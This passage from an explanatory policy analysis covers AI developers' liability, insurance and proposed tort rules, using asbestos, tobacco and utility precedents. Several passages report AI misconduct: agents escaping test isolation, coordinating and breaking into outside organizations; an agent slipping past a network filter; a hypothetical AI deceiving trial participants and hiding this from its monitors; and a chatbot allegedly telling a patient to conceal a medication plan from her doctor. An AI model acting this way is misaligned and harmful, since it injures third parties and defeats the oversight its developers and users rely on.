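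Proving causation could also be difficult. Someone whose bank password is stolen may never find out that the thief used AI. A plaintiff who does know which model was involved must also show that the developer's carelessness caused the harm, for example that more testing would have revealed the fault and led the developer to change the model. Weil thinks this will defeat many claims. Ramakrishnan answers that courts often relax the rules on causation when those rules would shut out a whole group of deserving plaintiffs, and he considers asbestos the most important example. But the courts relaxed the rules for asbestos too late to affect what manufacturers spent on protecting workers.

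Judges also sometimes limit a company's liability because the total would be enormous. If a developer thought it had a one in four chance of having to pay for a $125bn disaster, the precaution in the first table would be worth $31m a year to it, instead of $125m.

### What the chatbot suits have decided

The first major suit over a chatbot built on a large language model was *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, brought by a mother who blamed a chatbot for her son's suicide. In 2025 a federal court in Florida allowed claims to proceed and held that the chatbot was a product. Product liability claims can sometimes succeed without proof of carelessness. The ruling came before a trial, so it did not decide whether the chatbot had caused the death, and other courts need not follow it. A California state court had earlier held that social media platforms were not products, while a federal judge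 in the same state held that some of their features could be.

*Raine v. OpenAI* concerns a teenager who killed himself after ChatGPT allegedly encouraged him to. His family sued in August 2025, alleging that OpenAI had moved up the release of GPT-4o to beat Google by a day and squeezed months of planned safety testing into a week. In its answer that November, OpenAI said that it had tested the model thoroughly, including for its effects on users' mental health, and that the boy had a pre-existing mental illness.

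In October 2026 OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss three suits over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. The company argued that a chatbot is not liable when a criminal uses factual information, and that ChatGPT is not a product (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The plaintiffs amended their claims, and OpenAI again asked the court to dismiss them in November (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*). A ruling could show how courts will treat misuse by third parties, though a ruling about a shooting might not settle how they would treat a cyberattack.

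Another suit concerns Bowen Wan, an engineer with epilepsy who died in February 2026. Her parents allege that GPT-4o gave her a 25-day plan for coming off her medication and told her not to mention it to her doctor, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. OpenAI called her death heartbreaking and said it had since discontinued the model.

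The Wan family's lawyers point out that OpenAI's published rules for its models set a firm limit against reproducing copyrighted text but gave less authority to the guidance on medical advice. This could be a sign that liability makes developers more careful, since copyright owners had a well-established claim and money to pursue it, and Anthropic agreed to a $1.5bn copyright settlement. But the difference may have had nothing to do with lawsuits, because a rule against copying text is easier to write than one that separates useful medical information from dangerous advice.

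### Insurance

Asbestos makers often got product liability cover free with other policies, and PG&E had $1.4bn of insurance for the Camp Fire. AI developers can buy much less cover relative to the harm they might do. The reinsurer Munich Re offers up to $50m of cover for errors by AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a reprint of a *Wall Street Journal* report. That is 0.04% of a $125bn loss. The head of Testudo, an AI insurer, said the biggest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover if anyone sold it. Some insurers that specialize in AI estimate these developers' potential liabilities at tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars, although firms selling AI insurance have an interest in high estimates.

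In the filing for its planned stock market listing, Anthropic warned investors that the entire insurance industry might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident (National Law Review, *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*). Its insurance did not fully cover the copyright settlement. The company also disclosed uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover someone else's losses without limit (Sellers 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). If Anthropic gave these to its customers, it has taken on some of their liability instead of passing on its own.

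Ordinary business policies are also becoming less useful for covering AI risks. The insurance broker Aon estimates that over 90% of the AI risks insurers now cover fall under policies that don't mention AI. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy forms, published exclusions for injury and damage from generative AI. The insurer Berkley went further with an "absolute" exclusion for any use or development of AI by anyone, according to National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers*. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* reports that insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions across 49 states by the middle of the year. Insurers don't have to use the exclusions they file. Marsh, the largest broker, called such exclusions a backward step and said it would advise clients to buy from insurers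 that did not impose them.

The shortage of insurance can strengthen deterrence because developers must bear the losses they cannot insure, but it also means that nobody charges them more for taking more risk. Insurers often test a model before covering it, so even cover for a small part of the possible loss can show that an outsider has examined the system. Small bonds had large effects on Texas oil drillers for a similar reason, but drillers without a bond had to stop work, whereas an AI developer can still release a model that no insurer will cover.

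Some industry officials want the US government to cover part of AI developers' liability. Unless the government charged developers for the risk, this would weaken their incentive to take care, much as cost recovery did for PG&E.

### Could the tobacco pattern return?

AI developers could try to copy the cigarette makers by refusing to settle and making every case ruinously expensive for plaintiffs. They have the money, and the evidence is highly technical. Ramakrishnan expects plaintiffs to have trouble finding expert witnesses, because many independent specialists used to work for the developers. Some probably still own shares in them, and the organizations that test models need the developers' permission. In *Raine*, OpenAI also cited the boy's mental illness, much as the cigarette makers habitually blamed the smoker.

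AI developers would find it harder than cigarette makers did to exhaust the plaintiffs. Smokers' lawyers mostly worked alone until the 1990s, whereas courts are already handling many of the claims over GPT-4o together. Tech Justice Law (2026), an organization that represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits against OpenAI in one day in October. The same week, eight state attorneys general filed separate suits against OpenAI, but they shared lawyers and their complaints had large identical passages (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). These states sued less than four years after OpenAI released ChatGPT, while Mississippi sued the cigarette makers 40 years after the first smoker did.

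A chatbot conversation usually leaves a written record, whereas smokers who sued had to reconstruct decades of habits and brands. People harmed by someone else's use of AI never accepted the risk, so a developer could not use the tobacco companies' argument that the plaintiff should have quit.

The end of the tobacco litigation may be more likely to recur. Bernard and Hendrix note that many of the states' claims resemble those that Meta settled in August 2026. Under an industry-wide settlement with the states, developers could end up paying a similar amount per user, which they could add to their prices. Like the charge on each pack of cigarettes, such a payment would give them no reason to make the product safer.

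### Does liability discourage safety research?

A developer that tests for a danger and finds it creates evidence that its model can cause harm, which helps a plaintiff prove causation, and evidence that the company knew, which can lead to punitive damages. Wagner made this argument about toxic products in 1997, and Ramakrishnan thinks it applies especially strongly to AI. Regulators can require makers of cars and chemicals to test their products and report hazards, but AI developers face far fewer such requirements. They also have most of the relevant expertise, so outsiders may be unable to do the research that developers avoid.

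Ramakrishnan doubts that strict liability would solve the problem. Plaintiffs would no longer need to prove carelessness, but juries would still award more against a company that had known of the danger, and evidence of causation would harm the company even more. His example is a developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights, the numbers that allow anyone to run it. If a criminal uses a published model to attack someone, the victim may never be able to prove which model it was. If the criminal had to use the model through the developer's servers, there might be a log. Publishing the weights is therefore riskier but makes the developer less likely to have to pay. Under negligence, a jury could at least hold that choice against the developer.

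AI developers' publications seem to contradict this. Developers regularly release system cards, which describe a model's tests and dangers. Anthropic stated in its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 that the model without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Cigarette company lawyers controlled much of what the companies' scientists could study or say, and they would have fought hard to stop such a sentence from being published.

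Kierans and colleagues argue that good safety records reduce a responsible developer's liability. They cite research in which judges, lawyers and insurers said this was true of nuclear operators. But nuclear operators must keep such records, so their experience reveals little about a company that is free to keep none. The chatbot lawsuits show that publication can help either side. OpenAI cited its published safety scorecard in its defence in *Raine*, while the Wan family's lawyers used OpenAI's published rules to argue that the company knew how to build a stronger safeguard.

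State law accounts for some disclosure. California's Senate Bill 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to disclose their precautions against certain dangerous uses, but OpenAI published the GPT-4o scorecard before either became law. Company policy and reputation probably explain more, since developers want customers, governments and their own researchers to trust them. Anthropic disclosed risks in its filing because companies that sell shares to the public must tell investors about major risks, and investors can sue if they don't. This liability encouraged Anthropic to disclose risks that it might have had reason to hide if it were worried only about lawsuits from victims.

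None of this refutes Ramakrishnan. A system card shows only what a developer tested and chose to publish, so it doesn't show which experiments the developer never ran. His argument is also about whether liability reduces research and disclosure, which it could do even if developers still publish a lot. To test it, a researcher would have to compare what developers investigated before and after the first lawsuits, using internal records if possible. The public record does show that AI developers are much more open about their products' dangers than cigarette makers were.

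### The 2026 break-ins

In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged messages, and that about 700 had joined the attack. On July 30 Anthropic disclosed similar break-ins at three organizations, according to Anadolu Agency.

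| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| When | July 11 to 13, 2026 | From April 2026 |
| Who was harmed | Hugging Face | Three organizations; one model's malicious software package ran on 15 systems |
| Public claims for damages | None known | None known |
| What the developer changed | Paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28 | Halted external hacking tests and paused riskier training for several weeks |

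Van der Merwe and colleagues described a similar case in 2024, in which a computer worm escapes a developer's test environment and spreads around the world. They thought the developer could be liable for failing to contain it. The victims would need to prove negligence, because product liability covers only products a company has sold or distributed. The victims would have a reasonable case against Anthropic, which acknowledged that its tests had been misconfigured. But they might prefer to settle privately, particularly if they rely on the developers' models.

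The training pauses count as safety investment, because the developers gave up progress on their models to reduce risk. But the pauses came after the harm, and liability for these break-ins is unlikely to have been the main reason for them. If each of the four victims had lost $10m, their claims would total $40m, which is small for companies of this size. The developers may have feared a much larger claim after the next incident. They also had reason to worry about customers, investors and regulators. Sellers reports that Anthropic had received an investigative demand from the Federal Trade Commission. Some of the developers' staff presumably also thought that agents breaking into other companies was dangerous, regardless of the financial consequences. No public evidence shows how much each of these motives mattered.

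Before the break-ins, liability had not led either developer to contain its agents reliably. OpenAI's later changes did not fully solve the problem. On September 20, an agent in one of its training runs got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported.

The incidents also show that a developer owes little for a near miss under ordinary tort law. Compensation covers only the harm that happened, so if two attacks cause the same harm, the developer owes the same for both, even if one almost shut down a power grid and the other never could have. Weil proposes extra damages for near misses.

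### Delay, competition and the lack of a loss history

Harm from AI can lead to a claim much sooner than harm from asbestos. Hugging Face disclosed the attack within days, and OpenAI concluded on July 20 that its agents had probably carried it out. Bowen Wan's parents sued about eight months after her death. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that a final judgment can still take years. But at a discount rate of 8%, a dollar due in five years is worth 68 cents today, while a dollar due in 37 years, the delay in Borel's case, is worth about six cents. Some harms, such as damage to public debate, may never lead to a claim.

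AI developers' leaders have also taken the danger more seriously in public than PG&E's managers did when they scored wildfire risk. Friedman reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance of an AI catastrophe at between 10% and 25%. Someone who believes this already has a stronger reason for caution than any lawsuit could provide, because the catastrophe might kill him. He and his rivals continue to develop AI, which suggests that other pressures matter more, or that they think the technology will be safer in their hands than in someone else's.

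Competition is the most obvious of these pressures, and the liability formula omits it because the formula measures the benefit of a precaution but not its cost. If a month of extra testing would reduce expected damages by $1bn but let rivals take $5bn of business, the developer will skip it. Most of that $5bn would go to rivals rather than be lost to society, so the testing could still be worthwhile for everyone else. Elon Musk said in 2025 that he had held back on AI and humanoid robots until he realized that others would build them anyway, and that it was now "pedal to the metal". PG&E, by contrast, had no rival that could take its customers while it inspected a tower.

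Competition also makes it harder for a developer to pass damages on to its customers, unless its rivals face similar costs, as the cigarette makers did. No regulator controls AI prices, so developers have no promise that they can recover their costs. But this also means that no regulator can examine whether a developer acted prudently and make its shareholders pay if it did not, as California's utilities commission did with a utility in 2017.

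Finally, AI has very little loss history, so neither insurers nor managers deciding how much testing to pay for can estimate the chance of a catastrophe from past ones. The value of inspecting PG&E's towers also depended mainly on the chance of a fire, but PG&E could have learned more about that chance by sending someone up to look at the hooks. An AI developer has no equally simple way to find out how likely its next model is to cause a catastrophe.

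## Proposed AI liability rules judged by the cases

Like the companies in the earlier cases, AI developers may expect to pay for only part of the harm they risk. Most AI liability proposals are meant to make them pay for more of it. One other proposal would protect developers from some lawsuits if they let outsiders inspect their work.

### Damages for disasters that did not happen

A court can't collect full damages for a catastrophe that bankrupts the developer. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) proposes making the developer pay for that risk earlier, when an AI system causes a smaller accident that could easily have been much worse. The developer would be strictly liable for the actual harm and would also owe punitive damages based on the catastrophe its system could have caused.

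In his example, an AI system running a clinical trial of a risky drug can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into joining. It hides this from its human supervisors and from the AI system that monitors it. The drug harms 100 participants, who each lose $100,000, or $10m in total. The jury also finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1tn on average. That is an expected loss of $2bn, so each participant also receives $20m in punitive damages. A developer worth $10bn could pay these damages but could not have paid for the catastrophe.

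Such awards would also make it much harder to exhaust plaintiffs, as the cigarette makers did, because a law firm working for a third of the proceeds would earn about $670m from this one case. The rule might have helped with PG&E too. In 2008 a failed connector on the Caribou–Palermo line burned about five acres of forest, and PG&E owed little. If a jury had found that the line's old connectors carried a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $10bn fire, the company would have owed $10m more and had a good reason to climb and inspect the other towers.

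Weil concedes that his rule works badly if small accidents rarely come before large ones. If only one in ten such systems causes an accident that reveals the danger, the developer expects to pay $200m for a $2bn risk. A court could correct for this by multiplying the damages by ten, but the resulting $20bn would bankrupt the $10bn company. He also concedes that the cheapest ways to prevent small accidents might do little to prevent catastrophes.

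Weil's proposal also faces legal obstacles. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and they are reluctant to approve awards many times larger than the actual harm. In Weil's example, the punitive award is 200 times the actual harm. He thinks state courts have the power to change these rules, and legislatures could do it by statute.

Critics might also doubt that a jury can estimate the chance of a catastrophe. Weil replies that any policy on AI risk depends on such an estimate, and that a jury at least knows how one system failed. This is a fair answer to people who prefer regulation, but a regulator can revise a bad estimate the following year, while a company can't easily recover from a mistaken $2bn verdict.

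The asbestos and tobacco cases suggest a more serious problem, which is that much of the evidence about a system's dangers would come from the developer's own research. In the clinical trial example, if a study led the jury to double its estimate to 0.4%, the developer would owe another $2bn. The developer could also settle quietly, as Johns-Manville did in 1933. If it offered each participant $1m in return for silence, the participants would receive ten times their losses and the developer would save $1.9bn.

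Weil argues that strict liability encourages safety research, because a developer liable only for negligence can stop researching once it has adopted established precautions. He is probably right about research that makes the next system safer. But research into how dangerous the current system is could increase what the developer owes, and a single project may involve both kinds of research, as Liggett's work on its palladium cigarette did.

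### Liability or regulation first

Van der Merwe and colleagues want tort law to play a smaller part, filling the gap until lawmakers regulate frontier AI and then supporting the regulations. They think lawsuits adapt well to new technology, and that an industry would find many courts harder to influence than one agency. But the threat of a lawsuit gives a company no financial reason to prevent losses beyond what it could pay. Tort law also develops slowly, because most claims settle before a court rules on them. A regulator can require a precaution before anyone is hurt, even from a company with few assets.

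Weil answers that regulators understand the technology less well than the developers do. Rules can make companies adopt known precautions, but nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI systems reliably safe, so regulators have no method to require. A developer that expects to pay for the risk has a reason to look for one. Because courts are slow and companies respond to what they expect to pay, he wants legislatures to set the liability rules in advance.

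The asbestos case mostly supports van der Merwe and colleagues. Manufacturers already knew how to ventilate factories and print warnings, and a regulator could have required both decades before *Borel*. But regulation can also be too weak, as the official dust limit was.

Texas's bonding law supports Weil's point about legislation, since many of the smallest oil drillers left the industry as soon as the law applied to them. None of the cases directly tests his claim that strict liability would lead companies to discover new safety methods. The closest evidence is Viscusi and Moore's study of manufacturers, which suggests that moderate liability costs encourage research while very high ones discourage it. The punitive damages Weil proposes could easily make a developer's liability costs high enough to discourage research.

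Weil accepts that some harms need remedies other than liability. Suppose Meta publishes a model's weights and Chinese laboratories learn from them. OpenAI then feels pressure to hurry and releases a system that hurts people. No court would make Meta pay for those injuries, so Weil thinks some direct regulation of models with published weights may be justified.

### When more liability reduces safety spending

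Strict liability might also hold back useful innovation. Weil replies that, properly applied, it discourages only projects whose risks exceed their benefits, and that governments can subsidize AI research that benefits everyone. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show how liability could affect safety spending through profits.

In the model, a developer sells access to its AI system to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. The system sometimes causes costly accidents, for example by giving bad legal advice about a cancelled booking. More safety training makes accidents rarer, but each extra round helps less than the one before. At first only the travel agencies pay for accidents. Tsoy then makes the developer liable as well, and finds that safety investment rises and falls with this product:

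(1 − a − aₚ − w) × (b + bₚ)

The developer's new liability consists of aₚ, which training can't remove, and bₚ, which it can reduce. The terms a and b divide the travel agencies' own costs in the same way, with a also including ordinary production costs. The AI system costs w to run, and no customer would pay more than 1. The first bracket is therefore roughly the profit margin, and the second is how much the companies can save through training.

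Liability for preventable accidents raises preventable costs, so training becomes more valuable. Liability for unpreventable accidents cuts the margin, so the companies sell less and gain less from making each sale safer. If a new rule cuts the margin by 2% and raises preventable costs by 50%, the product of the two rises by 47%. If it cuts the margin by 10% and raises preventable costs by only 5%, the product falls by about 5.5%, and safety investment falls too.

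The harm from PG&E's worn hooks was preventable, because inspectors who climbed the towers could have found the wear. Much of the harm from cigarettes was closer to unpreventable, because burning tobacco produces carcinogens whatever the blend. Liability for that kind of harm works like a tax. It may still save lives by reducing sales, an effect that measuring only safety investment would miss.

Tsoy's model leaves out catastrophes, so it can't show whether the damages Weil proposes would do more good than harm. But it does suggest that it matters how much of a risk developers know how to reduce. If Weil is right that nobody can yet make the most capable systems reliably safe, some of developers' liability would be for risks they couldn't prevent, at least until research found a solution.

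### Making rivals pay the shortfall

Friedman would make other AI developers pay any damages that the responsible developer could not. He models this on state guaranty associations, through which insurers pay the claims of a failed insurer. Each developer's share would depend on its riskiness, estimated from figures such as the computing power it uses, the size of its models and its AI revenue.

Suppose a developer with $200bn of assets causes a $500bn disaster, and four rivals pay the remaining $300bn in equal shares. A precaution that lowers the yearly chance of this disaster by 0.1 percentage points is worth $500m to society.

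| Who benefits | Value of the precaution per year |
|---|---|
| The developer itself | $200m |
| Each of the four rivals | $75m |
| All five companies together | $500m |

The rivals would gain nothing from the precaution under ordinary liability, but under Friedman's rule they would have $300m a year at stake. They would also have much more expertise than a regulator. Friedman expects them to inspect each other, agree on safety standards and share tools that make AI systems safer. They would have to cooperate, because no single rival would spend $100m on inspecting the developer when its share of the benefit is only $75m. Friedman suggests exempting such agreements from antitrust law.

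The cigarette makers show how this could go wrong. They had no formal duty to pay each other's damages, but they believed that one company's defeat in court would bring claims against all of them. At least one rival allegedly threatened Liggett over its safer cigarette, which could have made every company easier to sue. A developer that shares its rivals' liability can reduce its expected liability payments by making a disaster less likely or by making courts less likely to hold anyone responsible. If one company wanted to publish evidence of a danger common to all large models, the others would have a financial reason to stop it, and an antitrust exemption would make it easier for them to meet.

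Developers would probably do some of both. They could hardly hide a disaster that cost hundreds of billions of dollars, or settle it quietly, so they would have a strong reason to prevent it. Hiding earlier evidence of the danger would be easier, but lawmakers could reduce that risk by limiting the exemption to agreements that the companies publish.

Friedman responds to a different objection, that companies would take more risks if their rivals covered part of the cost. His main answer is that rivals would pay only after the responsible company had exhausted its assets. But he worries that destroying a company might end valuable safety work or send its staff to a less careful competitor. To avoid this, rivals could start paying sooner, and the company would repay them over time.

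Another weakness of his formula is that it divides the bill by computing power, model size and revenue, which measure how big a developer is but not how careful it is. A developer that doubled its safety testing would owe the same share as before, much as a cigarette maker owed the same payment on every pack. As Friedman points out, the rule also achieves little if courts rarely hold developers liable, which was the cigarette makers' situation for forty years.

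### Compulsory insurance

Weil would also require developers to insure against the harm they might cause, with more cover for more dangerous models. A developer that could find neither an insurer nor investors willing to put up the money instead would not be allowed to release the model.

This would give someone outside the company the power to stop a release, as the Texas law did with drilling. It would also make the developer start paying for the risk before any disaster happened. If a $50bn policy covers a 1 in 1,000 yearly risk, a fair premium is $50m a year. A precaution that halves the risk saves the developer $25m a year from the start. Even a manager who might ignore the disaster because they expect to leave in five years would notice the premium.

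Insurance can also make companies less careful, because someone else pays for their accidents. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) examines when insurers' efforts to reduce risk outweigh this effect. Trout works for an AI insurance company, though the company did not fund the research. Insurers can make a policyholder pay the first part of any loss, base its premium on its risk, inspect it, or refuse to cover it. But they have failed in several industries, where some charged too little to win customers and some encouraged policyholders to take superficial safety measures or hide information.

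Trout thinks insurers have most to contribute on catastrophes that harm people other than a company's customers. Unlike customers, these people can't punish the company for a dangerous product by buying from someone else. Managers are also especially likely to misjudge rare disasters, as PG&E's managers did, and Trout thinks the founders of young AI companies tend to be overconfident.

He doesn't expect the market to provide the right insurance by itself. He wants a law that leads to a single specialist insurer for the few largest developers, which would cover only the catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. With no competitors, the insurer would have less reason to underprice the risk. The law would also bar a developer from relying on an insurer it owns, since that would leave the decision about risk inside the company.

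Trout says the specialist insurer would ideally be a mutual, owned by its policyholders. The developers would then pay for each other's disasters and could inspect each other through the insurer, which is close to what Friedman wants. They would also have the same shared interest in keeping damaging evidence out of court.

An insurance mandate makes developers safer only if insurers can tell careful developers from careless ones, which is difficult without a history of losses. Insurers might also be unable to cover a catastrophe in full, but the small Texas bonds suggest that a mandate could be useful even if the required insurance covers much less than the possible harm.

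### Protection in return for certification

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes reducing developers' liability when other people misuse their models. A government commission would license private organizations to write safety standards and audit developers against them every year. Developers could choose whether to take part. Nobody could sue a certified developer over such misuse unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

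A developer might look for the most lenient certifier. To discourage this, the commission could revoke the licence of a certifier that neglected its duties, and every developer it had certified would lose protection. A careful developer would therefore want to avoid a certifier known for approving careless developers. The threat of revocation is less convincing if one certifier covers most of the industry, because the commission might hesitate to expose all the largest developers to lawsuits at once.

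Ball compares AI to the telephone network, because people who lose money to a fraudster can't sue the phone company for carrying the calls. He argues that intelligence has so many uses that a court could call almost any crime committed with AI foreseeable and make the developer pay. He adds that only about half the money from American tort cases reaches the victims, and that lawyers often pursue the richest company involved instead of the one most at fault. The protection he proposes would not cover a model that escapes from its developer's own tests and attacks someone, so the developers would still have been liable for break-ins like those of 2026.

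One advantage is that a protected developer could study misuse with less fear of giving plaintiffs evidence. Some risk would remain, because a plaintiff could argue that the developer was reckless to release a model it knew was dangerous.

The main disadvantage is that a certifier might mostly read documents, like the consultants who praised PG&E's inspection manual without checking whether anyone followed it. Even a good certifier would give developers little reason to take precautions against misuse beyond its standards. If a criminal used AI to attack a power grid, protecting the developer would also leave victims with most of the loss, because the criminal couldn't pay for the damage. In Tsoy's model, dividing the same liability differently between a developer and its business customers changes only the price of access, but that result depends on both being able to pay.

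California considered a similar arrangement in Senate Bill 813 and gradually weakened it. ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework* names Fathom, where Ball was a fellow, as the bill's sponsor.

| Version | Effect of certification or an audit on a lawsuit | Source |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Immunity from civil claims over harm the certified AI caused | California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) |
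| May 2025 | A court presumes that the developer took reasonable care, unless the plaintiff shows otherwise | California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) |
| Signed September 9, 2026 | The audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case | GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) |

The May version resembled the presumption of prudence that California gives utilities with safety certificates. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* says the final wording is unclear but may let courts count an audit in a developer's favour.

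Under the final law, a developer can't win a case just by producing a certificate, but it has less reason to volunteer for an audit, particularly since a critical report might help a plaintiff. Auditors who want state recognition may charge the companies they assess, but their fees can't depend on the result. That rules out the most obvious kind of bias, although an auditor may still want to be rehired.

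### Caps with and without conditions

A cap on damages matters only if it is lower than what the company could pay. Suppose a developer with $50bn of assets could cause a $200bn disaster. Without a cap it can lose $50bn, so a precaution that lowers the yearly risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth $50m a year to it. A $100bn cap doesn't change this, but a $10bn cap reduces the value to $10m. The lower cap also removes the company's financial incentive to shrink a disaster that would still exceed $10bn. If a precaution would reduce the damage from $200bn to $30bn, the uncapped company would lose $30bn instead of $50bn, while the capped company would owe $10bn either way.

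Even a high cap can weaken deterrence if the company grows. A developer worth $50bn when it releases a model might be worth $500bn when $200bn in claims arrive, and the $100bn cap would then save it $100bn. The cap would also matter if insurers or rivals had to pay what the developer could not.

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped what nuclear power companies could owe and made them insure up to the cap, which left the public to bear anything above it. Weil says van der Merwe and colleagues suggested the law as a possible model for AI, but he disagrees. He argues that a cap is tolerable for nuclear plants because regulators know how to make them safe, while nobody knows how to do that for the most capable AI systems. He therefore wants AI developers to bear the risk of the worst disasters, either directly or through insurers.

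California's wildfire fund offers another precedent, because a utility without a valid safety certificate loses its cap. In the table, a similar rule applies to a developer that can pay for a $200bn disaster. The state requires one precaution, which lowers the yearly risk from 1% to 0.5%. Another precaution, which the state has not thought of, would lower it further to 0.25%.

| Rule | Value of the required precaution | Value of the other precaution |
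|---|---|---|
| No cap | $1bn | $500m |
| A $20bn cap for everyone | $100m | $50m |
| A $20bn cap only for developers that take the required precaution | $1.9bn | $50m |

The conditional cap gives the developer the strongest reason to do what the state requires, because a developer that doesn't comply would face the full $200bn. For other precautions, the incentive is as weak as under a plain cap. The wildfire law's record is consistent with this but can't prove it. Utilities filed their plans and kept their certificates, and PG&E greatly reduced fires from vegetation, but Edison left a disused line in the hills above Altadena. A conditional cap is therefore better suited to precautions that regulators already understand than to the unsolved problems that worry Weil.

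A state could make the cap depend on results instead of a list of precautions. The failed 1997 tobacco bill would similarly have penalized companies if smoking among young people didn't fall fast enough. Ball suggests that lawmakers might eventually judge certifiers by the number of incidents that cause injury or damage property. Catastrophes are too rare for this, so the state would have to count smaller accidents and near misses. But if a developer could lose billions of dollars of protection by reporting one, it would have a strong reason not to report it. A safer condition would let the developer keep its cap after an accident it promptly reported, and remove the cap if it hid one.
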